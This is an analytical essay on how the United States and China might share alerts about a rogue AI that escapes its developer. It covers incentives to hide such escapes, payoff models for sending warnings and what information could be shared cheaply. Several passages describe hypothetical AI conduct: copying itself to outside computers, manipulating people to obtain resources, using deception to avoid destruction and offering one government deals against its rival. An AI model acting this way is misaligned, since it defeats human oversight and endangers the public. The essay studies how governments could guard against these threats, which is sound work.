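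In The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, Craig Mundie, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, says that the two countries cooperated during the Cold War because of the Soviet Union, and that their common problem now is a technology. But he is mainly talking about the misuse of AI, through powerful hacking tools that leak to other people. Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations includes systems that evade human control in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. He calls the shared interest in avoiding "AI anarchy" the one thing that might bind the two countries, though he fears that controlling their technological competition may be impossible. In Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Greminger puts his hopes in a shared instinct for self-preservation.

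Chinese writers make similar arguments. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries could come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors. He would start with less sensitive subjects, because neither country will soon be open about its nuclear weapons. President Xi said in July 2026 that countries must keep improving measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American AI safety group, was collecting encouraging statements, so its memo is not a balanced sample of Chinese opinion.

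The repeated game from earlier sections partly supports the optimists. A common danger lowers P, the payoff when neither side shares. A rogue AI should also lower T, the payoff from cheating, because a country that weakens its rival's defences gives the AI more places to hide. If P for the rivals falls from 1 to −2 and T from 6 to 3, the weight they must put on the future falls from 0.8 to (3 − 2)/(3 + 2), or 0.2. That is slightly less than the allies needed.

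However, Germany was also an obvious common enemy during the Second World War, and Britain and the Soviet Union still hid most of their plans and weapons from each other.

### An enemy that one of the partners built

In the Second World War, Britain could tell Stalin about German tanks without revealing anything about its own. But a rogue AI would probably come from an American or Chinese laboratory, so sharing intelligence about it would also reveal information about one partner's best technology.

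As in the Shanghai health portal example, the technical details Chinese engineers would need to find an escaped American system could also reveal American technology and vulnerable computers. If American intelligence had spotted the system inside a Chinese network, warning China would also reveal that the Americans were watching that network.

A government can leave much of this out. As with a tear line, it can tell the recipient which internet addresses to block without explaining how it knows. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The first links were simple enough to explain without giving away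 weapons secrets.

AI safeguards may be harder than nuclear safeguards to separate from the system they protect. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has studied the nuclear case, points out in the magazine article *MAD problem* that data for monitoring AI safety is hard to distinguish from information that matters for developing AI.

### Reasons to stay silent

A country whose laboratory loses control of an AI has good reason to hide it. Foreign governments might demand compensation, and customers might abandon its companies. Developers already disclose less than they could. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the AI safety organization Concordia, cited in Jewish World Review. Even Australia, an American ally, did not learn of OpenAI's Medicare breach for about three months.

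An escape is harder to hide once the system has spread abroad, because foreign governments may detect it themselves, as Swedish instruments detected the fallout from Chernobyl. Openness can also be useful. Helen Toner, who runs a technology research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks the United States could influence China by honestly showing what it has observed. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to begin the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and let the Chinese ask questions. But such a briefing comes after the immediate danger has passed. A warning would be most useful in the first hours, when the developer still hopes to fix the problem before anyone notices and is probably most tempted to hide it.

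A government may also say nothing because it expects its rival to suffer more. If an escaped system damaged only Chinese banks, some American officials might feel no hurry to help. The United States and China both treat AI as a race. In September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause development "because the Chinese won't pause". R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that accepting limits on American companies would let other countries catch up. The institute still supports crisis channels because they would not hold back American AI.

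The usual answer is yes, because a rogue AI that can break into Chinese banks could soon break into American ones. This is convincing if the AI copies itself, but much less so if the damage stays in one country. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that intense competition makes diplomacy essential. He is probably right that rivals need to talk, but they may still keep quiet about a danger they expect to benefit from.

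### Telling a rogue AI from a state attack

The American research institute RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times. Participants played the president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In the scenario, a cyberattack crippled American infrastructure and killed dozens of people (*FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12*, 2025). The suspects included China, terrorists and a rogue AI, and each would require a very different response.

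Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre where Sun works, shares Al-Sayed's fear that governments may mistake system failures for hostile intent. If they do, even a truthful Chinese admission that a system had escaped might sound like an excuse.

AI can also make a country look guilty of something it hasn't done. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, retells a CNN report about an American analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in spring 2026, during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

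Such confusion makes a channel more valuable, provided that someone answers. In 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military was worried about a surprise attack. General Mark Milley reportedly reassured his Chinese counterpart that he would call first if the United States were going to attack (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

A government's denial is weak evidence, because a real attacker would also deny attacking. Practical help is stronger evidence, because a government would not normally help stop its own attack, though it might sacrifice part of an operation to hide the rest. If Beijing gave Washington the network addresses an escaped AI was using, American engineers could block them and see whether the attack slowed.

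### If the AI offers to help one side

A rogue AI might try to divide the governments hunting it, for example by offering China access to American military networks in return for computers to run on. Nobody has publicly reported such an offer, but AI systems have reportedly shown some of the skills it would require. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven signs that people may be losing control of a system, including manipulating people and recruiting them to obtain resources, and says that all seven have appeared in experiments or in real use. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) suggests that even a contained system might use deception or persuasion to avoid destruction.

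A government would have good reasons to refuse a deal with a rogue AI. It could not enforce the deal, and the AI could secretly offer the same one to the government's rival. A government that wants to keep power should also hesitate to depend on a system that has escaped its own makers.

These reasons would probably be enough for governments to refuse a rogue AI's offer in peacetime. A government that was losing a war might accept anyway, and each side might suspect that the other already had. Rivals could promise to tell each other about any offer they received. Reporting an offer would expose few technical secrets, and the AI would have less to gain by making one.

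### Minutes to decide

Ruhl imagines a system in a third country that starts accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The United States and China might have only minutes to respond together. Gruetzemacher also thinks some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. The American rules on originator control, by comparison, allow up to 24 hours even for an urgent request.

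Governments can make some of these decisions in advance. Gruetzemacher recommends different preparations for accidents and for systems that deliberately resist control. An accident might involve many AI agents competing for electricity or money so quickly that nobody can supervise them. Automatic circuit breakers could stop this, much as they halt trading when a stock market crashes, and he thinks governments could install them now with little political difficulty. A system that resists control would adapt to any fixed response, so officials would have to escalate deliberately, from isolating some computers to, in the worst case, cutting off electricity.

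Speed matters less if people lose control gradually, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consider most likely. Officials would then have time to exchange warnings, but might argue for months about whether the danger was real.

Even a slow response would be difficult if the system were running in several countries. Gruetzemacher points out that governments would have to coordinate or violate one another's sovereignty. If the United States disabled servers in Shanghai without asking, China could easily mistake this for an attack. The two countries would also have to agree on when to reconnect their networks, because the system might spread again from a single hidden copy.

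### What each side means by loss of control

American and Chinese experts who have held unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019 publish parallel glossaries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines "loss of control" as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system. The legal scholar Li Qiang wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He found no established Chinese definition of the term as applied to AI, so he proposed one.

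Li's definition also covers a system that fails to do what people intended. It even includes terrorists' use of AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which most American researchers would call misuse. The Chinese word for "controllability" is broader still. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion published by Stanford University, it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An official who had political control in mind might worry about a chatbot that criticized the party.

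Americans also disagree about what the term covers. Gruetzemacher uses it only when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so the Medicare breach would not count. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 US Senate bill that includes systems that behave contrary to human instruction, so the breach might count under that bill.

The two governments could avoid much of this argument by agreeing on a list of events. For instance, each could promise to send an alert whenever a system copied itself to computers that its developer did not control. Comparing definitions would still help them write the list, because it shows where they perceive different risks, as Dong Ting of Tsinghua told China Daily. But somebody would have to decide whether a particular event belonged on it.

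### Whether to send an alert

Suppose American officials discover that an American AI system has escaped and is running on servers in the United States and China. They can alert Beijing or say nothing. The numbers below are illustrative and use the same arbitrary unit.

An alert has a 0.3 chance of preventing damage worth 20, for an average gain of 0.3 × 20 = 6. Sending it exposes secrets worth 4. The net gain is 2, so the officials send it.

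If there is also a 0.3 chance that China misreads the alert or exploits it, with a loss of 10, the expected loss rises by 0.3 × 10 = 3, for a total of 7. This exceeds the gain of 6, so the officials say nothing. They would send the alert only if that chance were below 0.2.

Rules that both countries agreed on beforehand could change the decision:

| Agreed rule | What it changes | Net gain from sending |
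|---|---|---|
| None | | 6 − 4 − 3 = −1 |
| A standard form leaves out how the sender knows | Exposed secrets cost 2 instead of 4 | 6 − 2 − 3 = 1 |
| Staff test the line regularly, and an alert is not an admission of guilt | The chance of misreading or exploitation is 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 |
| The person who receives the alert may act immediately | The chance of preventing the damage is 0.4 instead of 0.3 | 8 − 4 − 3 = 1 |
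| All three rules | | 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 |

A rule can also defeat its own purpose if the standard form leaves out so much evidence that the chance of preventing the damage falls to 0.2. The net gain is then 4 − 2 − 3, or −1 again.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum that could work out such rules. Its members would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, establish procedures for alerts and review incidents afterwards. The reviews could increase the expected loss from staying silent. Suppose there is a 40% chance that China later discovers the Americans knew and said nothing, and that the Americans would then lose 5. Their expected loss from silence is 2, while their loss from sending the alert is 1, so the officials send it even without the other rules.

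The decision also depends on whose losses the officials count. If only a quarter of the damage would fall on the United States and the officials ignored the rest, the alert would gain them only 1.5. That would not outweigh the harm from exposing secrets, even if China were certain to read the alert correctly. To justify sending it, they would need to expect something in return, such as Chinese alerts about Chinese systems.

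A bigger threat makes sharing more attractive. Even with no rules, the officials should send the alert once the damage it might prevent exceeds about 23. If an AI threatened the survival of both governments, the damage would far outweigh the value of almost any secret.

But officials would seldom know this at the start. Suppose they see a 5% chance of damage of 200 and a 95% chance of damage of only 5. The average is 14.75, so they gain about 4.4 from the alert, less than the 7 they lose by sending it. Officials who would report a known catastrophe would therefore stay silent when a warning might help most. A promise to report certain events automatically, before anyone has estimated the damage, would help.

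### What rivals could share at low cost

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of AI safety research in which rivals might cooperate. They found common protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents, and methods of verifying claims about AI systems less risky than shared infrastructure or evaluations. Information about a rogue AI can be sorted in a similar way, although the costs would vary from case to case:

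| Information | What it could reveal | Likely cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of an attack, such as addresses and files the AI uses | Which networks the sender watches | Low if the signs come from a victim's own records |
| A request to shut down certain servers | That a system has escaped | Low, apart from embarrassment |
| Methods of testing for dangerous behaviour | Sometimes, how to get more out of a model | Low for most methods |
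| Results of tests on a particular model | Its abilities and weaknesses | High |
| Full records of what the AI did | How it works and which computers are vulnerable | High |
| The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | Almost everything | Too high |
| Intelligence from inside the rival's laboratories | Spies and secret access | Usually too high |

The low-risk items are more like the flight-safety calls over Syria than the Five Eyes' pool of raw intelligence. The recipient learns what to do or look for, but little about how the sender works.

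Governments could start by sharing even less than a list of addresses. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (corrective measures no longer work). Sending only the level would reveal very little, but the recipient would have to trust the sender's judgement. Steven Kelly, a co-author of the report, presented this approach in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) say they found a basis for structured dialogue there.

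A shutdown request would need little explanation, and the recipient could examine the servers before disconnecting them. The main risk is abuse. China might ask the United States to shut down servers hosting a dissident website, or either country might target a competitor's data centre. The rules could require the sender to identify at least one sign of the rogue system on each server.

Sharing test methods is a popular starting point. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), compares them to crash tests for cars. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's. *MAD problem* suggests that the United States and China could use the same tests and keep the results to themselves.

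There are exceptions even here. A good test of a dangerous ability can also help someone trying to build that ability. Some tests also depend on techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which developers can use to improve their products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a simple way to get better answers and later became part of some commercial systems.

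For the same reason, the Center for American Progress slightly overstates its case when it says that better techniques for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and control give no lasting competitive advantage. It recommends that both countries publish their latest research on these techniques. Training models on human feedback, a common alignment technique, also makes them more useful, so a company that publishes such work may help its competitors. The think tank's argument is stronger for methods that only detect or contain a misbehaving system. The United States might reasonably publish those even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could use them to keep an AI system from escaping.

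Several American specialists recommend starting small. At an event reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", starting with incidents that are already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would also keep export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. These proposals are realistic, but discussing public incidents would not show whether either government is willing to reveal a secret.

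A country would find it much harder to share a secret it had learned by spying on its rival. Suppose an American spy in a Chinese laboratory reported that the laboratory's newest model had escaped, and Chinese leaders either did not know or were hiding it. A detailed warning might protect both countries, but it could get the spy caught. American officials could use the incident channel to ask whether China had noticed anything unusual, without mentioning the laboratory, though Chinese officials might still guess why they were asking.
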